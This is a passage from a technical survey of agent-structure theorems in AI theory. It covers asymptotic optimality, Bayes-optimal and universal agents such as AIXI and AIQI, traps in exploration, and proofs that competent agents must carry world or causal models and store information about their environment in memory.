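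Recoverability is stricter than it looks when the horizon is fixed. Suppose that a wrong turn always delays the delivery robot by ten steps. Ten steps are a large part of a 44-step horizon, even after a million deliveries, so the environment would satisfy the definition only if recovery became ever quicker. If the horizon grows, a ten-step detour eventually becomes negligible. Leike and colleagues suggest discount weights of e^(−√*t*)/√*t*, which make the horizon grow roughly like √*t*.

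The converse of the theorem is false. A counterexample is a slot machine whose good arm always pays 1 and whose bad arm always pays 0, with a policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. After a million steps the policy has made 20 bad pulls, and its regret grows only logarithmically. But its shortfall is at least 1 − γ at every power of two, so it is neither strongly asymptotically optimal nor asymptotically optimal in mean. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, because the fraction of bad pulls goes to zero. Sublinear regret seems to be the better competence premise here, because 20 wrong pulls in a million hardly suggest that the system has failed to learn which arm pays.

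### Why a Bayes-optimal policy may stop learning

The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under a given prior over environments. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its prior covers all computable environments and favors those that short programs can describe. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior, though others may do better in particular environments.

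Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal over the class of all computable environments, because such a policy explores too little. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". At some point, the agent's current strategy is good enough that the agent expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

Cohen and colleagues give a numerical example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives nothing until some unknown step *i*, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 never gives a reward and divides the rest among the possible values of *i*, with earlier ones more likely. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying action 1 once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. But suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that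 action 1 never gives a reward is now 102/103, and one more try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent will receive half the reward it could have received from then on.

A Thompson sampler in the same position would keep checking action 1. At step 1,000 it has about a 0.9% chance of drawing an environment in which action 1 has already started to yield reward, and if it draws one, it tries the action. Neither agent is making an obvious mistake, since continued checking makes the sampler asymptotically optimal, while the Bayes-optimal policy avoids losing reward on those checks.

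The choice of prior is a more serious problem. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy π, even a silly habit, and any ordinary prior. It adds an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The added environment has weight 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior has weight ε/(1 + ε), where ε is small. While the agent follows π, both predict the same observations, so the weights never change. Deviating yields 0 in the added environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). Following π is therefore the better choice whenever the agent expects it to yield more than ε.

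For any computable policy, there is a prior whose Bayes-optimal policy performs almost identically to it in every environment. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, Leike and Hutter prove the stronger result that each policy is the only optimal one under some prior. They also give a prior under which every policy is optimal over that many steps.

Leike's thesis illustrates this with an agent that has to predict a sequence of bits. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, a Bayes-optimal agent will stick to it and do worse than random guessing. If the agent's horizon is a single step, it predicts well again because it ignores future punishment.

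A premise that a system is Bayes-optimal under *some* prior thus excludes almost nothing. The premise has to name a reasonable prior. When researchers train a network on many tasks, the distribution of those tasks can serve as that prior. Restricting the class of environments can also help. Leike reports that Bayes-optimal policies are strongly asymptotically optimal in environments with finitely many fully visible states, each reachable from every other, if the horizon keeps growing. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still make the Bayes-optimal policy keep repeating bad actions.

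Even with a reasonable prior, a Bayes-optimal policy need not learn anything. Leike and colleagues consider *n* slot machines with *n* + 1 arms each. On machine *i*, arm 1 pays 1 − ε, arm *i* + 1 pays 1, and every other arm pays nothing. If ε is small enough compared with the discounting, the Bayes-optimal policy always pulls arm 1, because each failed attempt to find the best arm would lose 1 − ε, while finding it would gain only ε per pull afterwards. Over *n* steps this policy loses ε*n*. Thompson sampling tries *n*/2 wrong arms on average before it finds the right one, so it loses about *n*/2.

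With 1,000 machines and ε = 0.01, the losses after 1,000 pulls are 10 for the Bayes-optimal policy and about 500 for Thompson sampling. The Bayes-optimal policy keeps losing 0.01 per pull, so after about 50,000 pulls its total loss overtakes that of Thompson sampling, the only one of the two with sublinear regret. Until then the Bayes-optimal policy has the lower loss, even though it is memoryless and does not identify which machine it is playing. Inferring learning from Bayes-optimality therefore requires a class of environments in which learning gains more reward than it loses.

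### Traps

A trap is a situation from which lost value can never be recovered, and traps affect asymptotic optimality and lifetime regret in opposite ways. In one environment, going left on the first step leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and going right leads to 0 forever. A second environment swaps these rewards. An agent can't find out which environment it is in before choosing. If it goes left, its regret over *T* steps is 0 in one environment and *T* in the other, and tossing a coin gives an expected regret of *T*/2 in both. No policy therefore has sublinear regret in every environment of a class that contains this pair, and an agent-structure theorem that assumed such regret would be vacuously true.

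Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, is easy to satisfy here. Nothing the agent does after the first step matters, so its shortfall from then on is zero even if it chose badly. Lattimore and Hutter noted in 2011 that an agent which leads itself into an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal, and they saw no way to avoid this in environments with traps. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* gives the extreme example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets a reward of 0 whatever it does afterwards.

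Asymptotic optimality has a serious defect as a competence premise, because a policy can satisfy it by falling into a pit. Suppose every environment in a class contains a pit, and the action "jump" at the first step always leads into it. The policy "always jump" is then strongly asymptotically optimal over the class, however complicated the environments are outside the pit, yet it has no memory, model or plan. Any theorem that derived interesting structure from asymptotic optimality over such a class would therefore be false.

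The class of all computable environments doesn't have this weakness, because no single action leads to a trap in all of them. But meeting the requirement in this class takes so much exploration that it endangers the agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal will almost surely be destroyed, unless it loses the ability to destroy itself.

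The proof assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent cannot reach a situation in which its value approaches the maximum of 1. It begins with the Try Everything Lemma, which covers any computable policy, any recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps *m*. The lemma states that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, infinitely often, follow that policy for *m* steps starting from that kind of situation.

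Suppose instead that the agent stopped after some number of attempts. Another computable environment looks the same up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after one more attempt. The agent would miss this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. Since the agent must do well in every computable environment, it can never rule out that the next attempt will bring the maximum reward forever.

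Suppose the agent keeps getting into recognizable situations where some course of action would cause a given event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent takes that course infinitely often. The chance that the event hasn't happened after *k* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^*k*, which goes to zero as *k* grows. If ε is 1%, that chance is less than 1% after 500 attempts. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it was unable to harm itself.

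A slightly milder result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, in which the event may remain accessible on a share of occasions that tends to zero. The result also covers Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp, with or without the assumption about heaven.

Not exploring may therefore be sensible. One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have tried it. Cohen and colleagues therefore find it reasonable that AIXI sometimes stops exploring. In his thesis, Leike states the dilemma in a form Toby Ord suggested: either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal.

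An agent-structure theorem based on asymptotic optimality in dangerous environments would therefore apply to reckless agents. It would exclude a cautious system that had worked out that some experiments were too dangerous to try, even though such a system seems more likely to have a world model and a planner.

### Repairing the premise

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, sort the ways around this problem into three groups. Researchers can assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge of the dangers, or let it ask for help.

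Most regret results take the first route. Some assume that the agent is periodically reset, and others that it can always get from any state to any other. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) notes that many proofs rely on ergodicity, which makes the environment settle quickly into a stable long-run pattern but is often hard to verify in practice. The paper relaxes this to the unichain condition, under which an agent following any fixed rule for choosing an action in each state ends up in a single set of states, wherever it starts. The condition still rules out a separate heaven and hell, since each would be a set of states with no way out.

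Plaut and colleagues also place asymptotic optimality in this first group, because an agent can make catastrophic errors and still satisfy it by doing its best afterwards. They consider the whole approach unsuitable where the stakes are high, since a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well later. For agent-structure theorems, assuming recoverability is still the most natural fix. Under that assumption, asymptotic optimality in mean implies sublinear regret, and sublinear regret is achievable. But the theorem then covers only environments where careless actions do little lasting harm.

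Prior knowledge is less attractive for this purpose. If someone tells the agent exactly which actions are fatal, or gives it a policy known to be safe, it no longer has to learn the most important facts about its environment. This makes the premise somewhat closer to fixed-policy competence.

Plaut and colleagues choose outside help. Their agent can ask a mentor to demonstrate what to do in its present state. It assumes that what is right in one state is a good guide to similar states, and asks only when a state is unlike any it has seen. They measure regret against the mentor's performance and prove that both the average regret and the rate of questions go to zero, even with irreversible mistakes, infinitely many states and no resets. Two earlier guarantees of this kind, both from 2019, covered only finitely many states. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, which explores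 only by handing control to a mentor. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control.

A mentor changes what a structure theorem could conclude from an agent's success, because that success depends partly on someone who already knew which actions were dangerous. The agent may only have copied that person's caution. Garrabrant's conjecture would cover this case, since it also includes a system's causal history, but a theorem about what is inside the system would have to account for the mentor's contribution.

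### A universal learner without a world model

Even where the premise is sound, it is unclear how much structure it implies. Leike and colleagues point out that the posterior of an asymptotically optimal Bayesian learner generally narrows to environments the learner cannot tell apart from the true one. These may still differ from the true environment in ways the learner's actions do not reveal. A Thompson sampler explores only policies that are optimal in some environment it considers possible, and in some classes of environments it never learns to predict what other policies would lead to. BayesExp, which explores to gain as much information as possible, does learn this. Both agents are asymptotically optimal, so that property alone does not guarantee that an agent learns what other policies would lead to in every class.

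*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) bears directly on Wentworth's version of the conjecture, which requires a separate world model and search process. The paper presents AIQI, the first agent with a proof of optimality in general environments that doesn't explicitly maintain a model of its environment. For each available action, AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of many possible predictors to predict the total discounted reward over a fixed number of future steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. It never simulates the environment or plans ahead.

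Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, they can set AIQI's parameters so that its shortfall eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. This is slightly weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, but no deterministic policy can achieve it when ε is below 1/4. The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture must include a predictor that is correct about the rewards AIQI will actually get. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe the general form of this condition, in which a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth if the truth is among its hypotheses. AIQI's future rewards depend on its own policy, which depends on the predictors, so the condition is partly circular. Kim and Lee resolve this with a theoretical device called a reflective oracle.

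AIQI is no safer than the other universal agents. Because its rate of random action never falls to zero, it will eventually try any short sequence of actions that keeps being available, including a fatal one. AIQI also has unlimited computation, so it does not rule out Flint's suggestion that efficiency might require modeling and planning to be separate. Its predictors may well contain a great deal of information about the environment, since the reward it expects after each action depends on how the environment will respond. But the predictors predict rewards, and two environments can give the same rewards while differing in what the agent can observe. Asymptotic optimality up to a small error, even across a very large class of unknown environments, therefore does not require a separate world model for a planner to use.

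## What competence in a known environment implies about structure

Several recent theorems assume fixed-policy competence from the first step instead of asymptotic optimality. The system does not have to learn during the run, but its behavior still carries a lot of information about the environment.

The best known of these theorems is in *General agents contain world models*, by Richens and colleagues. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, where the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The paper uses "world model" for an approximately correct list of these transition probabilities, which is enough to predict where any course of action will lead.

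The agent receives a goal at the start of each run. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these sub-goals or a choice between alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

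The competence premise is that for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

### How an either-or goal reveals a probability

The proof shows how an outsider can work out any transition probability by making the agent choose between two bets. Suppose the delivery robot comes to an icy corner, where turning right gets it onto the intended street with probability *p*. The outsider tells the robot to attempt this turn *n* times and to declare a bet with its first action. The robot achieves the goal if it starts by flashing its lights and at most *k* of the turns succeed, or if it starts by honking and more than *k* succeed.

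The robot can always get back to the corner, so it can complete all *n* attempts, and *p* is the only feature of the city that affects its chances. An optimal robot bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switches to "at most *k*" near *k* = *np*, the average number of successes.

If *p* is 0.7 and *n* is 10, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, so the robot honks when *k* is 6. The chance of at most 7 successes is 62%, so it flashes its lights when *k* is 7. An outsider who sees the switch at 7 estimates *p* as 7/10.

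A less competent robot may switch at the wrong place, but the premise limits how far off it can be. With a failure rate of 0.2, this robot must still switch at exactly 7, because the premise requires 80% of the best chance of success and the wrong bet would have only 54% at *k* = 6 and 62% at *k* = 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, both mistakes are allowed, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8.

In general, the outsider's estimate satisfies

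|estimate − *p*| ≤ √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(1 − δ)) ).

The goal has depth 2*n* + 1, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the bet takes one. With *p* = 0.7 and 100 attempts, the error is at most 0.046 for an optimal agent, 0.065 if the failure rate δ is 0.5, and 0.145 if δ is 0.9. With 1,000 attempts, the error is at most 0.046 even if δ is 0.9. Competence at long goals can therefore make up for frequent failure. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*n* plus a term proportional to 1/*n*.

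The bound allows the agent to be ignorant of rare events. If the turn succeeds once in a thousand times, there is a 90% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. The robot bets on "at most 0", and the outsider estimates *p* as zero. The robot would behave the same way if it believed success was impossible.

Depth is essential to the result. The paper also considers agents that are optimal only at goals that their next action settles. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether that action works 90% or 20% of the time. The paper proves that nobody can narrow down the transition probabilities at all from its behavior.

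The premise may be stricter than necessary in practice. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on random walks of various lengths. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guaranteed bound was useless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the depth of the goals the agents could competently pursue.

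The outsider looks only at the robot's first action, before it has tried the turn, so the robot must already contain the information about *p*. A robot that arrived in the city knowing nothing would have to guess, and if it guessed "at most 3" in the example above, it would have a 1% chance of success when 99% was possible. The premise therefore excludes systems that start out ignorant, however quickly they learn.

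### Random policies and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random. Without that assumption, a robot could choose every bet by tossing a coin. It would win exactly half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance, so it would achieve a failure rate of 0.5 while knowing nothing about *p*.

Cifuentes proves that the result holds again whenever the failure rate is below 0.5. The outsider now looks for the value of *k* at which the robot's more probable bet changes. The error still shrinks as 1/√*n*, but the guarantee is weaker. With *p* = 0.7, 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, the error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomize. Cifuentes suggests we should expect this, since an agent can use randomness to avoid working out exactly which strategy is best.

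The theorem also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same. This extension gives no reason to think that a competent agent keeps track of hidden states as it moves. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all *n* attempts without ever recognizing the corner, and the only choice it has to make intelligently is the opening bet. Cifuentes points out that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without realizing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

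In a further result, Cifuentes replaces the "at most *k* of *n*" bets with a much simpler choice between *r* successes in a row and *s* failures in a row. This choice involves only two sequences, whereas the original bets allow successes in any order and together cover all 1,024 sequences of ten attempts. If *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 100, an optimal agent prefers the run of successes when *r* is 29 and the run of failures when *r* is 30. These two preferences place *p* between 0.297 and 0.302. The error shrinks almost as fast as 1/*n*, and the number of goals needed for each probability grows only in proportion to *n*.

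In practice, an observer could never confirm the agent's competence at these simpler goals by counting how often it succeeds, because the chance of 100 failures in a row here is about 3 in 10^16. The better of the original two bets, by contrast, always has at least a 50% chance of winning.

### Gaps in the recovered model

Real agents are usually better at some things than at others, but the premise sets the same maximum failure rate for every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is a serious restriction. If a memoryless, deterministic policy is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. Small losses can multiply when a goal repeats the same task. If an agent's chance of completing a task is 99% of the best possible, its chance of completing it 100 times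 in a row would be only about 37% of the best possible.

Lu and colleagues therefore test the agent on one transition at a time. Their bets are on exactly *r* successes or exactly *r* + 1 successes, and again the switch reveals *p*. If the agent's choices are consistent with the true probability and a failure rate of δ, they certify that transition. The error of the estimate is then at most

1/(2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2δ).

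With *n* = 100, the reported guaranteed error is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the earlier theorem. The improvement depends on δ being small, because the new bound's second term doesn't shrink as *n* grows. For a fixed failure rate, the earlier bound is better once goals are long enough.

To certify an agent's competence, the tester must already have the true probability from a simulator or recorded data. Lu and colleagues prove that behavior alone can be misleading. Suppose *p* is really 0.3 and a robot bets on more than 5 successes in 10. This bet is bad, but it would be good if *p* were 0.7, so an outsider who assumes that the robot is competent would recover the wrong model. More generally, when an agent does badly enough at a set of goals, it is possible to construct a false environment in which the same behavior would count as competent.

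Lu and colleagues tested the effect of these gaps in a maze with 625 states. Their agent consistently found nearly the best route to a key and then a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent planned its routes with an explicit model that the experimenters had built from limited data, so the experiment tests whether certification finds the reliable parts of a model. It can't show that competent agents in general have models. Lu and colleagues make no claim about what an agent knows at uncertified transitions, since a failure there could come from bad planning as well as a bad model.

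### Causal models from announced changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem in which the environment varies and the objective stays the same. The agent makes a single decision, which is scored by a known utility function. The decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine the score, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't change which disease the patient has. The environment varies through interventions on those variables, such as setting one to a fixed value, either with certainty or with some probability. The competence premise is that under every such intervention, the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible.

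The proof again uses the point where the agent switches decisions. Suppose a disease has two strains, and drug A cures only strain 1 while drug B cures only strain 2. The doctor can't test for the strain. The experimenter announces that he will change each patient's strain to strain 2 with probability *q* and otherwise leave it unchanged. If a fraction *p* of patients naturally have strain 1, the chance of strain 1 after this intervention is (1 − *q*)*p*. An optimal doctor prescribes drug A as long as this chance is above one half. If the doctor switches drugs at *q* = 0.375, the experimenter can solve (1 − 0.375)*p* = 1/2 to get *p* = 0.8.

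By repeating this while holding other variables at chosen values, the experimenter can find how each variable depends on the others and which ones are causes. If the agent is optimal, this recovers the complete causal model of everything that influences utility, including variables the agent never observes. It fails only in a vanishing share of cases, such as when variables' effects on expected utility cancel exactly. For a slightly imperfect agent, the error grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these interventions.

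A causal model can contain more information than transition probabilities. Suppose two variables change together at every step. The transition probabilities may be the same whether the first variable causes the second or the second causes the first, and an agent that only pursues goals in this environment doesn't need to know which. But the direction of causation matters once someone intervenes on one of them. *General agents contain world models* concludes that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

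Richens and Everitt give the agent the intervention as an input, which they compare to an environment index, so the agent does not have to discover the change. The agent is like the robot whose dial names the city. In their example, a doctor moves to a new ward knowing that all its patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them and must use existing medical knowledge to work out what the treatment implies.

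Richens and Everitt acknowledge that a change is easier to handle when the agent is told about it. They argue that this strengthens the theorem, because an agent that does well without the announcement could do equally well with it by ignoring it. Any knowledge that the easier task requires is therefore also necessary for the harder one. This is correct for an agent that meets the regret bound without an announcement. But if an agent does well only after practicing in the changed environment, some of the causal information may come from that practice. Richens and Everitt allow for this in discussing transfer learning, where a system trained in one setting may receive some data from the new one.

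They also state that the theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and that it doesn't cover tasks where the agent's decision changes the environment before the utility is determined. They expect that the proof can be extended to such tasks, and that an agent's ability to cope with fewer interventions would still reveal part of the causal model.

### How many bits an optimal policy carries

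The theorems so far require competence at many goals or under many interventions. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a system with only one reward function and one environment, with *n* fully observable states and *m* actions. Its policy is memoryless and deterministic, so it assigns one fixed action to each state. They prove that if this policy is optimal, it carries exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

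With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible policies. The optimal action in each state carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the optimal policy carries 10 × 2 = 20 bits. An outsider who learns which policy is optimal can therefore rule out all but 1/1,048,576 of the possible environments.

The calculation assumes that the outsider starts with a uniform prior over all environments of this size. If we swap the effects of actions 1 and 2 in state 5 of any environment, the new optimal policy is the old one with those two actions swapped in state 5, and it earns just as much reward. Swaps like this can turn any policy into any other, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Harwood and colleagues also prove that exact ties for the best policy almost never occur. The policies therefore divide the space of environments into 1,048,576 equal parts, and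 learning which part contains the true environment gives 20 bits of information.

The result holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward, whether the reward is totaled, discounted or averaged, apart from a trivial exception when the run lasts a single step. The prior doesn't have to be uniform, as long as relabeling the actions leaves it unchanged. No prior can give more than 20 bits on average, because there are only 1,048,576 possible answers.

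Each of the 40 combinations of state and action has nine independent transition probabilities, or 360 in all, so the policy's 20 bits provide only about one bit for every 18 probabilities. By contrast, the behavior of an agent that is competent at deep enough goals reveals all 360 as accurately as we like. How much an agent's behavior reveals therefore depends heavily on how many goals it is competent at.

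The uncertainty in this calculation is the outsider's. Someone who already knew the environment would learn nothing about it from the policy. The outsider must also be told that the policy is optimal. If a person picks an action for each state by rolling a four-sided die, the resulting policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of being optimal. If it is optimal, an outsider who learns this gains the same 20 bits, even though the person who rolled the die knew nothing about the environment. A system that had to find good actions on its own would need to gather such information in its memory during the run.

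Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about the form or implementation of a world model; a ten-row table can hold all 20 bits. They would like to extend the result to policies that have memory, act at random, can't see the whole state or are only nearly optimal.

### What the knowledge tells us about the system

None of these premises restricts where the system's knowledge comes from. Richens and his coauthors write that a competent agent "must have learned" a model, but their proofs would work equally well if an engineer had computed the right actions and installed them, in which case the engineer may have done the learning instead of the agent. Richens and Everitt present it as a strength that their theorem holds however the agent was trained.

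The outsider also has to be able to query the system. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and trying every *k* from 0 to 100 for each would take about 200,000 queries, all from the same starting state. An ordinary run with a single goal would reveal only a tiny part of the model. But the method doesn't require access to the system's internals, so it could work on a neural network whose weights are secret.

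Because the theorems don't depend on the agent's internals, they also fall short of Wentworth's conjecture. A lookup table of the robot's 200,000 answers would yield the same transition probabilities without having a separate part that makes predictions for a planner. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that its theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the causal theorem also leaves open whether and how the agent represents the model internally.

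The theorems also do not establish that the system could acquire its knowledge again. If the city closes a bridge and nobody tells the delivery robot, the robot answers the outsider's questions as before, and the outsider recovers a model of the old city. Another robot might give the same answers today but notice the closure tomorrow and change its routes. Both satisfied the premise before the bridge closed, so the theorem cannot distinguish between them. Richens and colleagues recognize that the competence they assume is limited to environments that someone can model well enough in advance. In other environments, they write, an agent will have to do some of its learning while it acts.

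## What having to identify the environment adds

If one program has to do well in every city where the delivery robot might end up, the program can't contain information about which city that is. The robot has to get this information from its history and keep it in its memory state for as long as it matters. Adaptive competence therefore supports the conclusion that part of what the system knows about its environment must have entered its memory during the run, which fixed-policy competence does not.

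### Information that the program cannot contain

A short derivation makes this exact. Suppose chance picks the environment *E*, and the system's program is the same whatever *E* turns out to be. Let *H* be the history up to some moment and *M* the memory state at that moment. Let Π be the policy that *M* fixes, meaning the action the system would take in each state if its memory stopped changing. The environment can affect the memory only through the history, and it can affect the policy only through the memory, so the four form a chain:

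*E* → *H* → *M* → Π.

According to the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no step along such a chain can add information about its starting point. Therefore

I(*E*; Π) ≤ I(*E*; *M*) ≤ I(*E*; *H*).

Here I(*E*; *M*) is the mutual information between environment and memory, the average number of bits about *E* that an outsider gains by seeing *M*. If Π is optimal in *E*, the left-hand side is the information that an optimal policy carries about its environment. In Harwood and colleagues' setting, this is *n* log₂ *m* bits, or 20 bits with 10 states and 4 actions. The memory must then hold at least 20 bits about the environment, while the program holds none.

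A system that ends up with the optimal policy in only 90% of environments must still have at least 17.5 bits in memory, so lucky guesses can't replace this information. The figure comes from Fano's inequality, which limits how often a guess can be right given the information it is based on.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, build the same idea into their definition of an agent, which requires the agent's next action to be independent of the environment given the history. They also point out that an agent needs fewer bits to find a nearly optimal action than the best one. If the two slot machines from earlier are equally likely, a player needs one bit to be sure of pulling the better arm. A player who may pull the wrong arm 10% of the time, at a cost of 1/30 of a payout per pull, needs only about 0.53 bits. If one machine is far more common than the other, always pulling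 the same arm can be good enough on average, and the player then needs no information.

The bound therefore depends on the environment class and on how much loss the premise allows. If a single policy is optimal in every environment of the class, that policy carries no information about which environment the system is in, and the memory can be empty.

The derivation also doesn't specify what form the information takes. A system that records its whole history satisfies the bound, because the record contains all the information in the history. A lookup table with a row for every history satisfies it too. The table is the same in every environment, but the system's current row depends on what has happened so far.

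The information may even be stored outside the system. A robot that chalks an arrow at each junction can follow the arrows later without remembering the street plan. A theorem about memory has to either count such marks as memory or assume that the system can't make them.

### Repairing the good regulator theorem

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a system's memory must hold something more specific than a number of bits. The post begins with Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 proof, in which a regulator sees the exact state of the system it controls and aims to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They show that the best regulator, if it contains no unnecessary randomness, responds to each state in one fixed way, and they call such a regulator a model of the system. But a device that copies its input to its output also meets this definition,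 and few people would call it a model.

A commenter, TurnTrout, also objected to the aim. If a city's streets tend to fill with garbage, and a regulator could clear them only some of the time, doing nothing gives the most predictable outcome, so a regulator that did nothing would count as good. Another commenter replied that "good" in the original paper only meant good at keeping things regular. Wentworth's version avoids the issue by having the regulator maximize expected utility.

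The main change is that information arrives in two rounds. The regulator first receives data about a hidden state and stores a summary. It then receives a second input, which in Wentworth's phrase "chooses which game" it will play. It has to act on the summary and the second input alone, because it no longer has the original data.

Suppose a delivery robot's morning drive gives it evidence about whether a bridge is open, and given that evidence, the probability that the bridge is open is *p*. In the afternoon, a dispatcher assigns a delivery. The robot can take the bridge, which works only if the bridge is open, or a detour, which works with a known probability λ that depends on the address. The robot should take the bridge if *p* is greater than λ and the detour if *p* is less than λ.

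If λ is always 0.5, the robot only needs to remember whether *p* was above 0.5. It can treat a morning that led to *p* = 0.6 exactly like one that led to *p* = 0.9. But if some addresses have λ = 0.75, the robot has to distinguish the two mornings, because at those addresses it should take the detour after the first and the bridge after the second. If λ can be any number between 0 and 1, then for any two values of *p*, some address has a λ between them, so the robot has to remember *p* itself.

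Wentworth's general result is that the summary must be equivalent to the posterior, the probabilities of the hidden states given the data. The proof has two halves:

- If two sets of data lead to different posteriors, then by assumption there is some game in which they call for different actions. An optimal regulator must therefore store different summaries for them.
- If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the best action is the same in every game. A regulator that stores as little as possible will therefore store the same summary for both.

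The assumption about games, which must hold for every pair of different posteriors, forces the regulator to keep the posterior. The requirement to store as little as possible only removes extra information. Without that requirement, the robot could keep a full recording of its morning, from which an outsider could still calculate *p*. The theorem is somewhat less surprising than its conclusion suggests, because it assumes tasks that together require every distinction the posterior contains. It also assumes exactly optimal play. If small losses were acceptable, the robot could round *p* off.

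The hidden state can be the identity of the environment, in which case the memory must hold a probability for each environment in the class. The regulator can achieve a perfect score however poor its data are, because it is judged against the best use of those data. But it can't influence which data it gets, so it never has to give anything up to learn which environment it is in.

The theorem doesn't specify when the first round takes place. One commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. This treats the training data as the first round and the weights as the summary. The conclusion follows only to the extent that training makes the weights both optimal and free of surplus information. Because that training ends before the network is put to use, the conclusion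 also wouldn't show that the network can identify a new environment during a run.

### Two domains and one shared state

Yamin and colleagues prove a result about learning during the run, for an agent without a domain index. The theorem compares two domains that meet at a shared state *s* and satisfy three conditions there:

- In each domain, every policy that is close enough to optimal has a probability of at least ρ of being in state *s* at a certain time. This time is *t*₁ in the first domain and *t*₂ in the second.
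- For some goal, the good actions at *s* in the first domain and the good actions at *s* in the second have no member in common.
- In each domain, any good action at *s* is worth at least *g* more than any other action, even if the agent plays perfectly afterwards.

The competence premise is that for every goal and in every domain, the agent's value from the start is within ε of the informed optimum. The conclusion is a lower bound on how much the agent's memory at *s* differs between the two domains:

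distance ≥ 1 − ε/(ργ^*t*₁ *g*) − ε/(ργ^*t*₂ *g*),

where γ is the discount factor. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of memory states. It is 0 if the memory looks the same in both domains and 1 if no memory state can occur in both.

Suppose ρ is 0.9, γ is 0.99, both times are 3, the gap *g* is 0.5 and the agent's loss ε is at most 0.05. Then the distance is at least 0.77. If the two domains are equally likely, an outsider who could read the agent's memory at *s* could name the domain correctly at least 89% of the time.

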